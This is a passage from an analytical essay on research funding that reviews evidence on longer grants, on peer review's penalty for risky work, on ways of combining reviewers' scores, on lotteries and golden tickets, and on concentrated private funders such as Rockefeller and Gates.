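Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of extra years when the annual budget stays the same. Comparing the second and third would show whether the same total has a different effect when scientists have longer to spend it. All three groups would need the same freedom to change direction and the same renewal rules, announced in advance. Otherwise, scientists with four-year awards might expect an easy renewal and behave as if they had eight years.

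Other grants could weaken the experiment. A scientist with a four-year award and two R01s may feel more secure than one with only an eight-year award. The funder would have to limit outside grants or at least record them. It should also exclude scientists without tenure or analyse them separately, given Myers and Tham's results.

Before the work started, scientists and independent reviewers would estimate each project's chance of success, so that researchers could measure risk without waiting for papers. Afterwards, the scientists would report every failed project, including unpublished ones, and experts would judge the results without knowing which terms each scientist had received. The trial should run for at least a decade, because HHMI investigators began to outperform the controls only after four or five years.

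The trial would also have to be large. The uncertainty in the HHMI estimates suggests, very roughly, that it would need about 320 scientists in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in top-1% papers, and nearly 1,600 in each for the same chance of detecting a 20% increase. HHMI appoints too few investigators to run such a trial alone, but the NIH makes enough awards.

Even this trial would measure only how the terms affect people who had already applied. If Myers and Tham are right, much of the effect of longer awards comes from attracting different applicants. To test that, the NIH would have to randomly assign different terms to different fields, advertise them, and compare who applied and what they proposed.

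| Programme | Feature varied | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Pioneer Award, 2004–2006 | Freedom, five years of generous money and prestige, without renewal | Finalists, matched R01 holders, HHMI investigators, and R01 portfolios of equal cost | Higher rated impact than R01 work; fewer total citations than most portfolios; about a third of projects failed |
| MIRA | Support for a whole laboratory, generally for five years | R01 renewals | 86% renewed, against 45.3%; not a measure of risk-taking |
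| Canada's Foundation Grants | Selection of people for awards of up to seven years | Project grants | Larger gender gap in success rates; no test of the effect on research |
| Japanese block funding | Money without a competition | Competitively funded projects | Less novel on average, but relatively more novel for junior and female scientists |
| US tenure | Job security without new research money | The same academics before tenure | More novel papers and fewer in the top 5% by citations |
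| Myers and Tham's imaginary grants | Length and amount, at random | Grants with other terms | Slightly more willingness to take risks with longer grants, among tenured professors only |

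## Whether peer review penalises risky research

A trial of longer awards would include only applicants whom a panel had already approved. If panels reject the riskiest proposals, those projects would never enter the trial, and longer awards wouldn't help them. Scientists have long complained that peer review works this way, but Azoulay and Greenblatt found surprisingly little evidence for the complaint when they began their study of NIH renewals. The HHMI comparison doesn't provide that evidence, because HHMI's terms could encourage more risk than the NIH's even if study sections treated risky and safe proposals alike.

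### A hundred thousand renewal decisions

Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at whether the NIH renewed riskier grants less often, judging each grant's risk from its papers. Their study covers 103,164 funding cycles between 1980 and 2015, held by 37,222 scientists. Each cycle is one round of an R01 or a near equivalent. The NIH renewed 40.4% of first cycles and 51.5% of later ones, or 45.2% overall.

Their four measures are the spread in citations among a grant's papers, the disruption index of its most disruptive paper, how far the scientist had moved from earlier topics (pivoting), and how far the grant's topics were from those of other grants in the field (standing out). They adjust for the year, the length of the grant, the study section, the university's NIH funding, and the scientist's age, sex, degree, earlier citations and earlier NIH funding.

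The table gives percentage-point differences in the chance of renewal. For three of the measures, "low risk" and "high risk" mean the bottom and top tenth of grants. For disruption, they mean grants whose most disruptive paper fell in the bottom or top tenth of all biomedical papers that year.

| Measure of risk | Low risk against the middle | High risk against the middle | Gap between low and high | Gap after adjusting for publications |
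|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in citations | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The 9.5-point gap for the spread in citations is about a fifth of the average renewal rate, and it compounds over a career. At these rates, a laboratory that always did low-risk work would have a 26% chance of winning two renewals in a row, against 18% for one that always did high-risk work. Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that the penalty shrinks at later renewals. The penalty also appears across the NIH's institutes, and its size stayed fairly stable over the period.

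On every measure, more than half of the gap between the least and most disruptive grants comes from the least disruptive grants' lead over the middle group. The least disruptive grants gained 8.9 points over that group, while the most disruptive lost 2.2. Panels may therefore favour visibly safe work more than they penalise risky work. Both habits leave less money for risky projects, but a special programme for the boldest scientists would not reduce the advantage that very safe work has over ordinary research.

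### Whether to adjust for publications

A panel deciding on a renewal reads the papers from the last cycle, so risky grants may lose out simply because they produced fewer or weaker papers. The last column of the table adjusts for the number of papers and the standing of the journals. Without this adjustment, a weak scientist's failure to win renewal could be mistaken for a penalty on risk. However, a project may have produced few papers because it was risky, and adjusting for them then removes part of the penalty the study is meant to measure. The adjustment also makes the comparison odd, because a risky project with as many good papers as a safe one probably had a better scientist or better luck. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore report the results with and without the adjustment.

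The adjustment roughly halves the gaps for citation spread and disruption. After it, highly disruptive grants are 0.8 percentage points more likely to win renewal than the middle group, though the difference is not significant at the usual level. The remaining disruption gap comes entirely from the higher renewal rate of the least disruptive grants. The penalty for pivoting grows, however, which means that scientists who changed direction were less likely to win renewal than others with similar numbers of papers in similar journals.

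The pivoting result may reflect who applies for renewal rather than how reviewers treat risk. A renewal extends an existing line of research, so a scientist who has moved on may let the old grant lapse and apply for a new one. The public data don't show who applied. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most people did, because the renewal rate in their sample for 2015 (35.9%) was close to the official success rate for renewal applications (34.5%). This is only a rough check, since a scientist who fails one year may succeed the next. They also point out that if scientists with risky projects don't apply because they expect to lose, the effect on research is much the same as if reviewers had rejected them. This argument doesn't cover scientists who have lost interest in the old topic.

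Some scientists had announced a change of direction in their original proposal, and the panel had approved it. They faced about the same penalty as the others who changed direction, which suggests that reviewers were not objecting only to departures from the plan.

Azoulay and Greenblatt report an association and don't claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates. They estimate that unmeasured differences between grants would have to matter more than all the measured ones to explain away the penalty. They also think the true penalty is larger than their estimates, since their data leave out grants that produced no papers and proposals that never won a first award. In a Brookings (2023) proposal, Azoulay suggests using the NIH's application records to find out whether risky projects face a penalty at that earlier stage too.

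Azoulay and Greenblatt's revised abstract gives no new estimates, but it defines risk more precisely, as a scientist's choice beforehand to commit effort to a project whose range of possible outcomes is wider, or less well understood, than those of the alternatives. This definition is better, but it makes the gap between the idea and the data more obvious, because a paper that nobody cites may come from a bold project or from a dull one that the laboratory carried out badly.

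### Why novelty fares differently

More novel grants were more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. This seems to contradict an experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), in which reviewers gave very novel proposals lower scores.

The researchers ran the experiment inside a real competition at an American medical school. The school invited ideas for research on endocrine disease, offered $2,500 for each of the 12 best, and planned to spend $1 million on seed grants in a second round. It received 150 short proposals. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school and randomly assigned each 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, and never met as a panel.

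The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's subject-heading pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. A librarian assigned the headings. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for the topic, the applicant's publications and features of the text such as its length. That gap is about one standard deviation of all the scores. Nearly all of the effect came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

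Because the researchers assigned reviewers at random, they could also measure the causal effect of expertise. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws. But they could not assign novelty at random, and they concede that very novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

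In *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020), Packalen and Bhattacharya looked at funding rather than review scores, examining which published biomedical papers had NIH support and how recent the ideas behind them were. The NIH supported novel work more often than less novel work, but with a delay, so papers based on the newest ideas had NIH support less often than those based on slightly older ones. They concluded that the NIH had become more conservative in this respect despite its efforts to fund innovation. They acknowledge that the pattern reflects both what scientists proposed and what panels chose.

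The findings are easier to reconcile because the studies define novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues count combinations that nobody had published before. Azoulay and Greenblatt count combinations that first appeared in the previous three years, which could include a technique that many laboratories have just taken up. Packalen and Bhattacharya's delay is consistent with both findings, since an idea might seem doubtful when it first appears and exciting a few years later.

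The stage of review also matters. The medical school's reviewers saw untested ideas, while an NIH panel considering a renewal sees published results. By then, a novel idea has passed one panel and produced at least one paper. If the first panel was hard on novel proposals, those it approved should have been unusually strong and therefore likely to do well at renewal. The reward for novelty at renewal is thus compatible with a penalty at the first review.

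The NIH's scoring criteria also gave reviewers a reason to treat novelty and risk differently. Reviewers scored each application for significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment. A new idea could raise the innovation score, but no criterion rewarded uncertainty about whether the project would work, and a doubtful method could lower the approach score.

Some studies of funders nevertheless use novelty as a proxy for risk. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) does this for the European Research Council. The proxy could be misleading, since someone who measured only novelty in the grants Azoulay and Greenblatt studied would have wrongly concluded that the NIH welcomed risk.

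### Averaging the scores

One explanation for the penalty is the way agencies combine reviewers' scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically base decisions on the simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from everyone. Suppose four reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10, with 10 the best. A solid proposal gets 6 from every reviewer, and a controversial one gets 1, 1, 9 and 9. The solid proposal wins by an average of 6 to 5, although half the panel thought the controversial one outstanding.

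The controversial proposal would win under other rules, by 6.3 to 6 if the funder ignored each proposal's lowest score and by 9 to 6 if it counted only the highest. The outcome under the usual rule also depends heavily on individual critics. If one of the two critics had given a 6 instead of a 1, the controversial proposal would have averaged 6.25 and won.

Whether the average gives the wrong answer depends on why the reviewers disagree. If each score is the proposal's true quality plus some random error, the average is the best estimate available, and the two 9s are no more informative than the two 1s. But if the supporters understand something that the critics have missed, averaging discards that knowledge. A funder might also prefer the controversial proposal, despite a high chance of failure, if a great success is worth many times more than a modest one.

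Carson and colleagues tested whether active biomedical researchers would choose by the average, giving a large sample of them a series of choices between proposals with different patterns of scores. Unlike the agencies, the researchers did not simply follow the average. Some of the conservatism of grant review may therefore come from the rule for combining scores, which a funder could change without finding reviewers more willing to take risks. But the participants weren't deciding who would really get money, and they chose on the basis of other people's scores. They might have taken fewer risks if they had needed to read the proposals and defend their choices.

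It is hard to tell how often averaging decides real NIH competitions, because the agency destroys reviewers' individual scores to protect their confidentiality. Even its own staff can see only the averages.

Averaging scores penalises risk in particular only if risky proposals divide reviewers more than safe ones do, and there is some evidence that they do. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an experiment by Gallo and Schmaling in which 605 experienced reviewers scored mock review statements. Scores varied more for the statements describing higher risk. Novelty doesn't seem to have the same effect. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied 49 journals and found that reviewers disagreed about equally over papers at all levels of novelty. If the same is true of grants, averaging would penalise risky proposals but not novel ones, much as in Azoulay and Greenblatt's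 data.

### Discussion, feasibility and self-censorship

Panel discussion can lower a controversial proposal's average score. In an experiment by Lane and colleagues, which Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, reviewers who were shown other reviewers' scores lowered their own more after criticism than they raised them after praise. If, after a discussion, the two supporters in the example lower their scores from 9 to 7 and the two critics raise theirs only from 1 to 2, the proposal's average falls from 5 to 4.5.

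Real discussions seem to have a similar effect. In a study by Carpenter and colleagues, as summarised by Wang, discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. Discussion therefore made panels stricter than their members had been beforehand, but we can't tell from this whether the applications that fell below the line were risky.

Many panels also give one or two members the main responsibility for each proposal. An unusual project needs an enthusiast, and a group of two readers is less likely to include one than a group of twenty. If each scientist had a 10% chance of loving the idea, two readers would include an enthusiast 19% of the time and twenty readers 88% of the time. The enthusiast would still have to persuade the others, unless the rules gave a single strong supporter some weight.

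Reviewers may also give more weight to feasibility than to possible gains. Applicants respond by collecting preliminary data and proposing work they know they can do. Heimo Müller describes this in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), drawing on almost four decades as an applicant, coordinator and panel member, mostly in Europe. He thinks applicants learn from one competition to the next to play down uncertainty, stress feasibility and specify results in advance. A proposal that admits nobody knows the answer then looks weak beside one with detailed deliverables. His essay offers observations and no data, but one would expect people who need the money to behave this way.

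If scientists censor themselves in this way, the system could be conservative even if reviewers were neutral. The Fast Grants recipients who said they would change their research if they were free to choose may have been reacting to what they believed panels wanted. A funder that quietly changed its scoring rules would then see little difference until applicants noticed. Any improvement would also be hard to measure, because the boldest ideas would never have been among the rejected applications.

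Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that the NIH's caution could "contaminate" other funders through self-censorship, because scientists who train in NIH-funded laboratories learn to prefer safe projects and may send safe proposals to every funder. In 2012 the NIH provided 27% of all American funding for biomedical research and nearly two-thirds of the public and philanthropic funding.

### Whether the penalty is too large

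A lower renewal rate for risky work is not necessarily a mistake. Scientists may be overconfident about their own ideas, and somebody has to filter out the poor ones. A panel that excused every disappointing result would also renew some weak laboratories. Public funders have to justify their renewal decisions to taxpayers as well.

Panels also seem to recognise good work. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's sample, grants that the NIH renewed produced papers that eventually averaged 663 citations per grant, compared with 422 for the other grants. Patents cited the renewed grants' papers nearly twice as often. Danielle Li and Leila Agha likewise found in 2015 that NIH review scores predict a grant's later impact.

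Other studies have found that peer review predicts success much less accurately. Wang describes a study of 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, in which researchers tested whether review scores could identify the grants that led to a paper in the top tenth by citations. Given one grant that led to such a paper and one that didn't, the scores would have ranked them correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance. In 2018, Guthrie and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of grant review and concluded that it was at best a weak predictor of later performance.

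These studies can follow only funded grants, so they can't show whether panels were right to reject the other proposals. A panel might be good at spotting hopeless proposals but unable to rank the good ones. Its scores would then predict little among funded grants, but peer review would still be useful. If scores predicted poorly near the funding line, that would be a reason to doubt a penalty based on small differences in score, but not a reason to fund proposals at random from all those submitted.

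Azoulay and Greenblatt judge whether the penalty is excessive by looking at cases where reviewers have little evidence, such as new fields and new investigators. They argue that a sensible funder should tolerate more risk in these cases, because nobody knows how valuable the research might become and the funder could learn a lot by letting it continue. But they found that new investigators faced a larger penalty on most of the measures. Members of the national academies faced a smaller one, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

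The evidence on new fields is mixed. The penalty for pivoting was more than 50% larger in grants of above-average novelty. But when the economists compared the most novel quarter of grants with the rest, they found no difference in the penalty for citation spread or disruption. In the revised abstract, they write that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for more novel research, which is a fair description.

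Reviewers also have a legitimate reason to be harder on newcomers. They know less about them, so a poorly cited paper should lower their opinion of a newcomer more than their opinion of a scientist with a long record. This could account for some of the extra penalty. It explains the penalty for pivoting less convincingly, since a change of topic is not in itself a bad result. But new investigators may also have to pivot to show their independence from the laboratory that trained them.

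### What happened to the risky grants that passed

Azoulay and Greenblatt give another argument that the penalty is excessive, based on a method the economist Gary Becker devised for studying discrimination. If an employer demands more of one group of applicants than another, the people hired from that group should be better workers. Likewise, if panels demand more of risky projects, renewed risky grants should do better than renewed safe ones.

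Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the most disruptive grants a little over twice as often as papers from the middle group. Patent citations were 46% higher for grants with the widest spread in citations and 36% higher for those that had pivoted most. They were 16% higher for grants that stood out most, but that difference could be due to chance.

These results depend partly on how many papers each grant produced. A grant with many papers is likely to have a wider spread in citations and also gives patent holders more to cite. Adjusting for the number of publications removed the advantage of grants with a wide spread, and those with the narrowest spread then had 64% more patent citations than the middle group. The advantages for disruption and pivoting remained, at 55% and 66%.

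Becker's argument also works best for borderline cases. If panels held risky projects to a higher standard, risky grants that barely won renewal should outperform safe grants that barely won it. Azoulay and Greenblatt instead compare averages across all renewed grants. Risky research may well produce more spectacular successes, and a few of these could raise the average for risky grants even if panels had applied the same standard to everyone.

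The patent figures also don't show what the scientists did with the renewed money, because the papers come from the same funding cycle that provided the measures of risk. The economists also looked at the following cycle and again found better results for riskier grants on the whole, though scientists who had pivoted published fewer papers. They consider this evidence less persuasive, because they are largely using past citations to predict future ones. The patents are a reason to think that risky NIH research has been valuable, but we can't tell from them how many of the rejected renewals the NIH should have funded.

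### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder chooses at random from some or all of the rest. Suppose a funder can support 20 of 100 proposals. It might fund the ten highest-ranked outright and draw ten more from those ranked 11th to 50th. A controversial proposal in 40th place would have a 25% chance instead of none. One in 60th place would still have no chance, so a lottery does little to help ideas that most of the panel thinks are wrong.

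There is a good case for lotteries near the funding line, where the ranking is largely luck. Graves and colleagues simulated an Australian grant competition with different reviewers on the panels. Of the 620 proposals that won funding, 59% would have gone unfunded in some of the simulations. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand already uses a ballot for one of its schemes after reviewers have screened the proposals. In a survey that Wang cites, about two in three applicants favoured it. Surveyed scientists elsewhere accepted lotteries more readily when peer review came first. These findings are evidence that funders can run lotteries without alienating applicants. They don't show whether scientists propose bolder projects when they know that part of the decision is random, which is probably the more important question.

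### Golden tickets and runners-up

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a ticket since 2017. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) described a similar plan in 2023 and proposes trials in its 2027 budget request. Reviewers would often have a use for the ticket. In the part of a Swiss competition for which individual votes are available, at least one reviewer rated 53 of 239 rejected proposals above the funding line.

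Published research on the Danish scheme consists of interviews and surveys of its grant holders, so Wang instead used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations. This computer science conference publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Wang took 10,625 papers it rejected between 2017 and 2024 and compared methods of choosing which ones it should have accepted if it had had more room. For each method, he measured how often other researchers later cited the selected papers.

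To imitate a golden ticket, he favoured papers whose highest score was far above the next highest, after accounting for the average. He mainly compared these with the runners-up, the rejected papers with the best average scores. With room for 10% more papers, the runners-up ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than the papers with one strong supporter (95% interval about 4 to 11 points). The papers with one strong supporter did about as well as rejected papers drawn at random.

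Choosing papers by their highest score also worked better than choosing at random. But after accounting for the average score, Wang found no clear sign that an unusually high score predicted anything. An enthusiastic review was a good sign mainly because papers with one tended to have better reviews overall.

This is evidence against the idea that lone supporters usually know something their colleagues don't. It is weaker evidence about golden tickets, because Wang had to guess from the scores where a reviewer would have used one. A reviewer with a single ticket for a whole competition would presumably save it for an exceptional case, and might choose a proposal that another reviewer also liked. Wang's method would miss the controversial proposal in the earlier example, because its two highest scores are both 9.

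Reviewers of conference papers, unlike reviewers of grant proposals, can also read the results, so most of the scientific risk is over. Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and the rest probably include many failures. His main comparison uses average citation percentiles, in which a paper that transforms a field counts for barely more than a very successful one, so it gives little evidence of which method found the few great discoveries a funder might hope for.

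When the 2009 stimulus gave the NIH extra money, its heart, lung and blood institute funded 165 R01 applications that had missed the usual cut-off. Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference in citation impact per million dollars between these grants and 458 that had met it. Park and colleagues found that projects funded with the extra money led to fewer papers with fewer citations. Both findings can be true, because the institute's 165 grants were smaller and shorter, so they could produce less in total and still have as much impact per dollar.

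Funding more runners-up therefore seems a safe use of extra money, but it would do little to correct a bias against risk. Runners-up are the proposals whose average panel scores fell just below the funding line. If averaging pushes controversial proposals well down the list, lowering the line slightly will mostly help conventional projects.

### Changing the reviewers, or the programme

Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that funders reward enthusiastic support instead of consensus, include reviewers from a wider range of fields, and consider whether reviewers have taken risks in their own research. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, reviewers from other fields were more generous, which gives some support to including them. But the experiment also suggested that experts' rankings were more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, especially for the best proposals. A panel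 of outsiders might therefore let through more bad ideas as well as more bold ones.

A funder can also leave ordinary review as it is and set up a separate programme for risky work, as the NIH did with the Pioneer Award and similar schemes. In 2021 the NIH made 106 of these awards, worth $329 million over five years, equivalent to 1.4% of the number of R01-type awards that year and 1.8% of the money. Even if every award went to a project that a study section would have rejected, most scientists would still have to plan their careers around ordinary review.

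One of the critics, Bhattacharya, has since gained the power to change that system. He was a Stanford professor when he and Packalen studied the NIH's support for new ideas, and by July 2025 he was the agency's director, according to Naked Capitalism's *Funding the Fundamentals of Biomedical Science* (2025). Stanford FSI's *Encouraging Edge Science through NIH Funding Practices* summarises a policy brief in which the two had recommended that the NIH reform the review process, rethink how it selects panel members, measure success in a way that tolerates more failure, measure the novelty of ideas directly, and help the careers of scientists who work on new ideas.

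Measuring novelty directly would need care, because a target for it could lead scientists to propose more work that is new but safe. Azoulay and Greenblatt's results suggest that NIH panels already reward novelty at renewal. Packalen and Bhattacharya's concern is closer to risk, since it is about ideas so recent that few people have tested them. Tolerating more failure would address risk directly.

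Azoulay's Brookings proposal includes four ideas for randomised trials of changes to NIH review. The trials the NSF has proposed could also provide better evidence than conference papers. Wang's results suggest that these trials should compare golden tickets both with a lottery and with an equal number of awards to the next proposals in the ranking. Otherwise the NSF might credit golden tickets with successes it could have had by funding a few more proposals.

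## What happens when a few private funders decide

A golden ticket lets one reviewer overrule a panel once. Many private foundations give their staff or founders that power over every grant, so a scientist rejected by study sections may find funding there. But when a field depends on a few such people, their mistakes are harder to escape than a panel's.

### Concentration and conformity

Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from a few independent sources. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each source's share, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total, which gives an "effective number" of sources. If one funder provides 60% of a field's money and four others provide 10% each, the squares add up to 0.40, so the field has the equivalent of 2.5 equal funders. If two of the small funders copy the large one's choices, the field in effect has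 one source with 80% and two with 10% each, and the effective number falls to about 1.5.

Funder conformity occurs when researchers narrow their work towards what they think their funders believe. This can happen even when a funder would have welcomed disagreement.

A field can have either problem without the other. A single funder can support many views if it lets many people decide what to fund. Each US national laboratory, for example, sets aside part of its overheads for early-stage projects that it chooses itself. IFP's *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* credits this decentralised funding with early support for research on CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Separate funders can still share the same view if they consult the same experts or hire staff from the same laboratories.

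### Four routes to a narrower field

Suppose a field has two competing theories, A and B, and its largest funder believes A. The funder could choose people who already work on A, or announce that it wants to develop A and invite proposals. Researchers who prefer B could propose work on A because they need the money. Grantees who find a flaw in A could keep quiet about it.

Open steering of this last kind is the easiest to defend, because donors are entitled to have goals, applicants know what the funder will support, and critics can dispute the choice in public. It does harm mainly when supporters of B have no other funder to apply to.

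Choosing like-minded grantees isn't dishonest either, but it can lead a funder to overestimate the evidence for its own views. If 90% of its grantees believe A because it chose people who already believed it, their agreement is not additional evidence for A.

When researchers adapt their plans to suit a funder, the field may lose ideas they had good reasons to pursue. Genetics, for example, would have lost gene targeting if Capecchi had taken his reviewers' advice. Sometimes, though, a researcher changes direction because the funder has made a good argument, which is reasonable.

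Silence does the most damage, because other scientists keep relying on A after somebody has found the flaw. It also misleads the funder, who can't tell a grantee who is keeping quiet from one who agrees.

All four routes lead to many papers on A, so counting papers can't distinguish them. Selection would show up in what grantees worked on before they first applied, and adaptation in changes of topic around the time they applied. Detecting silence would require surveying researchers anonymously about their views and comparing the answers with what they publish.

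### The case for letting one person decide

Suppose each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of liking an unusual idea. If at least two of three reviewers must like it, the idea has about a 10% chance of being funded. With a single reviewer the chance is 20%, and with five who can each fund it alone, it is about 67%. Bad ideas also become more likely to be funded this way, so letting individuals decide alone is worthwhile only if they have some judgement.

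The best evidence comes from ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy that funds energy technologies too uncertain for industry. Its programme directors are technical experts on three-year terms. Each one designs a programme, invites proposals, collects outside reviews and then recommends what to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Directors see the reviewers' scores but needn't follow them, so *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) could compare the directors' choices with those a panel would have made.

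The economists studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. Most had two to four reviews, with scores from 1 to 5. They then took 165 finished projects, worth $393 million, and checked whether each one's average score ranked high enough to win funding without the director's help. If a programme funded nine proposals, they looked for the nine with the best averages. By this test, 55% of the projects owed their funding to a director's discretion. The figure would have been close to 69% if directors had ignored the scores, so the directors partly agreed with the reviewers.

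Directors also gave more weight to a proposal's supporters than to its critics. When Goldstein and Kearney considered the highest and lowest scores together, each extra point on the highest score raised the chance of funding by about 16 percentage points, while the lowest score made no clear difference. A proposal with scores of 1, 1, 9 and 9, like the one that lost under averaging, might have done well with such a director. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even when average scores were the same. However, only 2% of reviews used the word, and the economists tested fifteen words, so this result could be partly due to chance.

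ARPA-E reviewers who called a proposal "risky" tended to score it higher than other reviewers did, which is surprising if peer review penalises risk. ARPA-E had told applicants that it wanted high-risk ideas, and the reviewers may have scored the proposals with that in mind. Ordinary panels may therefore be cautious partly because of what funders ask of them.

The projects that directors had rescued did about as well as the rest on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. But the estimates are imprecise, and for publishing at least one paper, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points worse to 9 points better. Projects with an especially low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The study also can't show that directors chose better than a panel would have, because the high-scoring proposals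 they turned down never got the money. Kearney discloses that he is an investor with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

Clancy's *Can taste beat peer review?* describes a study by Card and DellaVigna of nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals, including those the editors rejected. Among papers with similar referee reports, the ones editors sent back for revision later received many more citations than the ones they rejected. Publication in a top journal explained at most half of the gap. Editors therefore seem to notice things that referees miss, though grant officers have to judge plans rather than finished papers.

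People with discretion don't always use it. From 1990 to 2006, staff at the US National Science Foundation could award up to $200,000 for a speculative project without outside review. According to Clancy, they made about 5,000 such awards, worth $284 million. That was about 0.6% of the agency's budget, though the rules allowed 5%. Officers who expect blame for failures and little credit for successes may be as cautious as any review panel.

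### BP's search for heretics

In 1980 the oil company BP let the physicist Donald Braben set up a programme called Venture Research, which used no peer review. Applicants telephoned or wrote a page at most, then talked at length with the two or three scientists who made the decision. They had to explain why the usual agencies would probably refuse them. Successful applicants could change direction whenever they liked. Stevenson's *BP Pumps Money Into Unlikely Projects, From Plants To Lasers* mentions the chemist Dudley Herschbach, whom the National Science Foundation had rejected three times shortly before he won a Nobel Prize.

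Braben (2018), in *Searching for credible heretics*, says he and his colleagues considered about 10,000 proposals and chose 37, and that at least 16 of these radically changed how people think about an important subject. The programme cost about £20 million, and he estimates that the commercial value of the results is probably more than £1 billion.

Braben was defending his life's work when he made these claims, and he was also urging universities to set up similar programmes. The numbers also vary between accounts. The LessWrong post *Book review*, which summarises one of his books, gives his count as 14 successes among 26 groups, at a cost of £30 million. RAND's *Venture Research* mentions about 30 researchers and small teams, but it is based on Braben's own books, so it is not independent confirmation of his figures.

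Even if the count is right, we don't know how the chosen scientists would have fared without BP. Braben picked one applicant in 270, and people of that quality might have found money elsewhere eventually. Nobody followed up the other 9,963. But Braben concedes that roughly half of the projects didn't transform anything, which suggests that the programme took real risks. *Book review* describes funding for three years at a time, with renewal depending on whether a group's plans were still challenging. These terms are close to the best ones in Manso's model for scientists whom a funder trusts to work hard.

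### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

Braben's programme was a small addition to a large public system. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who took charge of the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in the early 1930s, had much more influence over his field. He wanted to apply the tools of the physical sciences "to the problems of living matter" (the Rockefeller Foundation's *Warren Weaver comes to the Foundation*, quoting him).

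Weaver chose scientists largely through personal knowledge. In notes for new officers, which Nintil quotes, he advised them to visit scientists at home and to interview fellowship candidates in their laboratories, sitting on stools and smoking with them. He distrusted written references because he thought everyone exaggerated in them. Instead, he wanted officers to spend years getting to know shrewd scientists who would tell them frankly about younger colleagues. Although he was willing to take risks on new fields, he wanted officers to support only candidates about whom they had no hesitation.

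This method could pick up things that no application would mention, but it could also exclude people for reasons that had little to do with their science. Weaver described a man who was almost certainly the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees, but who swore violently and didn't take baths, so hardly anyone would work with him. A study section would have had only his proposal to judge. Scientists whom none of Weaver's friends knew would also have been at a disadvantage.

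The programme is also a clear example of a funder openly steering science. According to the forum post *A report on scientific branch creation*, the division funded "quantitative biology" from 1933 at the expense of all other areas of science. The Rockefeller Archive Center recounts that Weaver renamed the programme several times before settling on "molecular biology" in 1938. That was 15 years before Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA, and even in the mid-1940s scientists considered moving into the field a gamble.

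The forum post concludes that Weaver "basically created" molecular biology. The National Academy of Sciences' *Warren Weaver* (2024) claims more generally that he profoundly influenced the development of biology worldwide. In *The management of science* (1976), a history of Weaver's work as a manager, Kohler writes that Weaver deeply influenced several disciplines and singles out biochemistry, which already existed. In the early 1980s the historian Pnina Abir-Am questioned how much a foundation's policy can help create a new discipline, and several other scholars published replies.

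The dispute is hard to settle because Weaver, like HHMI, picked people who were already excellent, and in his case nobody has a control group. The field's name also came late, which suggests that the "field" was at first partly a description of what Weaver's grants had in common. There is better evidence that he redirected research, because money that had been available for other sciences went to biology, and people trained in physics and chemistry followed it. To show that he created the field, a historian would need to find that similar work didn't develop where Rockefeller money was scarce.

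The foundation's dominance did not last. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, reports that by 1951 industry and public funders were pursuing the field energetically, and the foundation moved its money to agriculture.

### The malaria "cartel"

In February 2008 the press obtained a memo in which Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained to his director-general about the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. He wrote that its money had left many leading malaria scientists "locked up in a 'cartel'", with each scientist's funding linked to that of the others (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation*, 2008). He said this gave them an interest in protecting one another's work, and that independent reviewers were becoming hard to find. He also feared that the foundation would take over the WHO's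 role in making policy.

By 2008, the Gates Foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) compares this with an average of $84 million a year in the 1990s, presumably for all funders. If the others had kept spending at that rate, the foundation would have provided 64% of the total. A field's funding can therefore become much more concentrated even when other funders spend as much as before.

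Independent reviewers can still become scarce, because their supply depends on the share of experts a funder supports rather than its share of the dollars. If 60% of a field's experts hold one funder's money, three reviewers chosen at random will all be free of it only 6% of the time. Reviewers who hold that money won't necessarily be biased, but Kochi was describing the conditions in which grantees might keep quiet about each other's mistakes.

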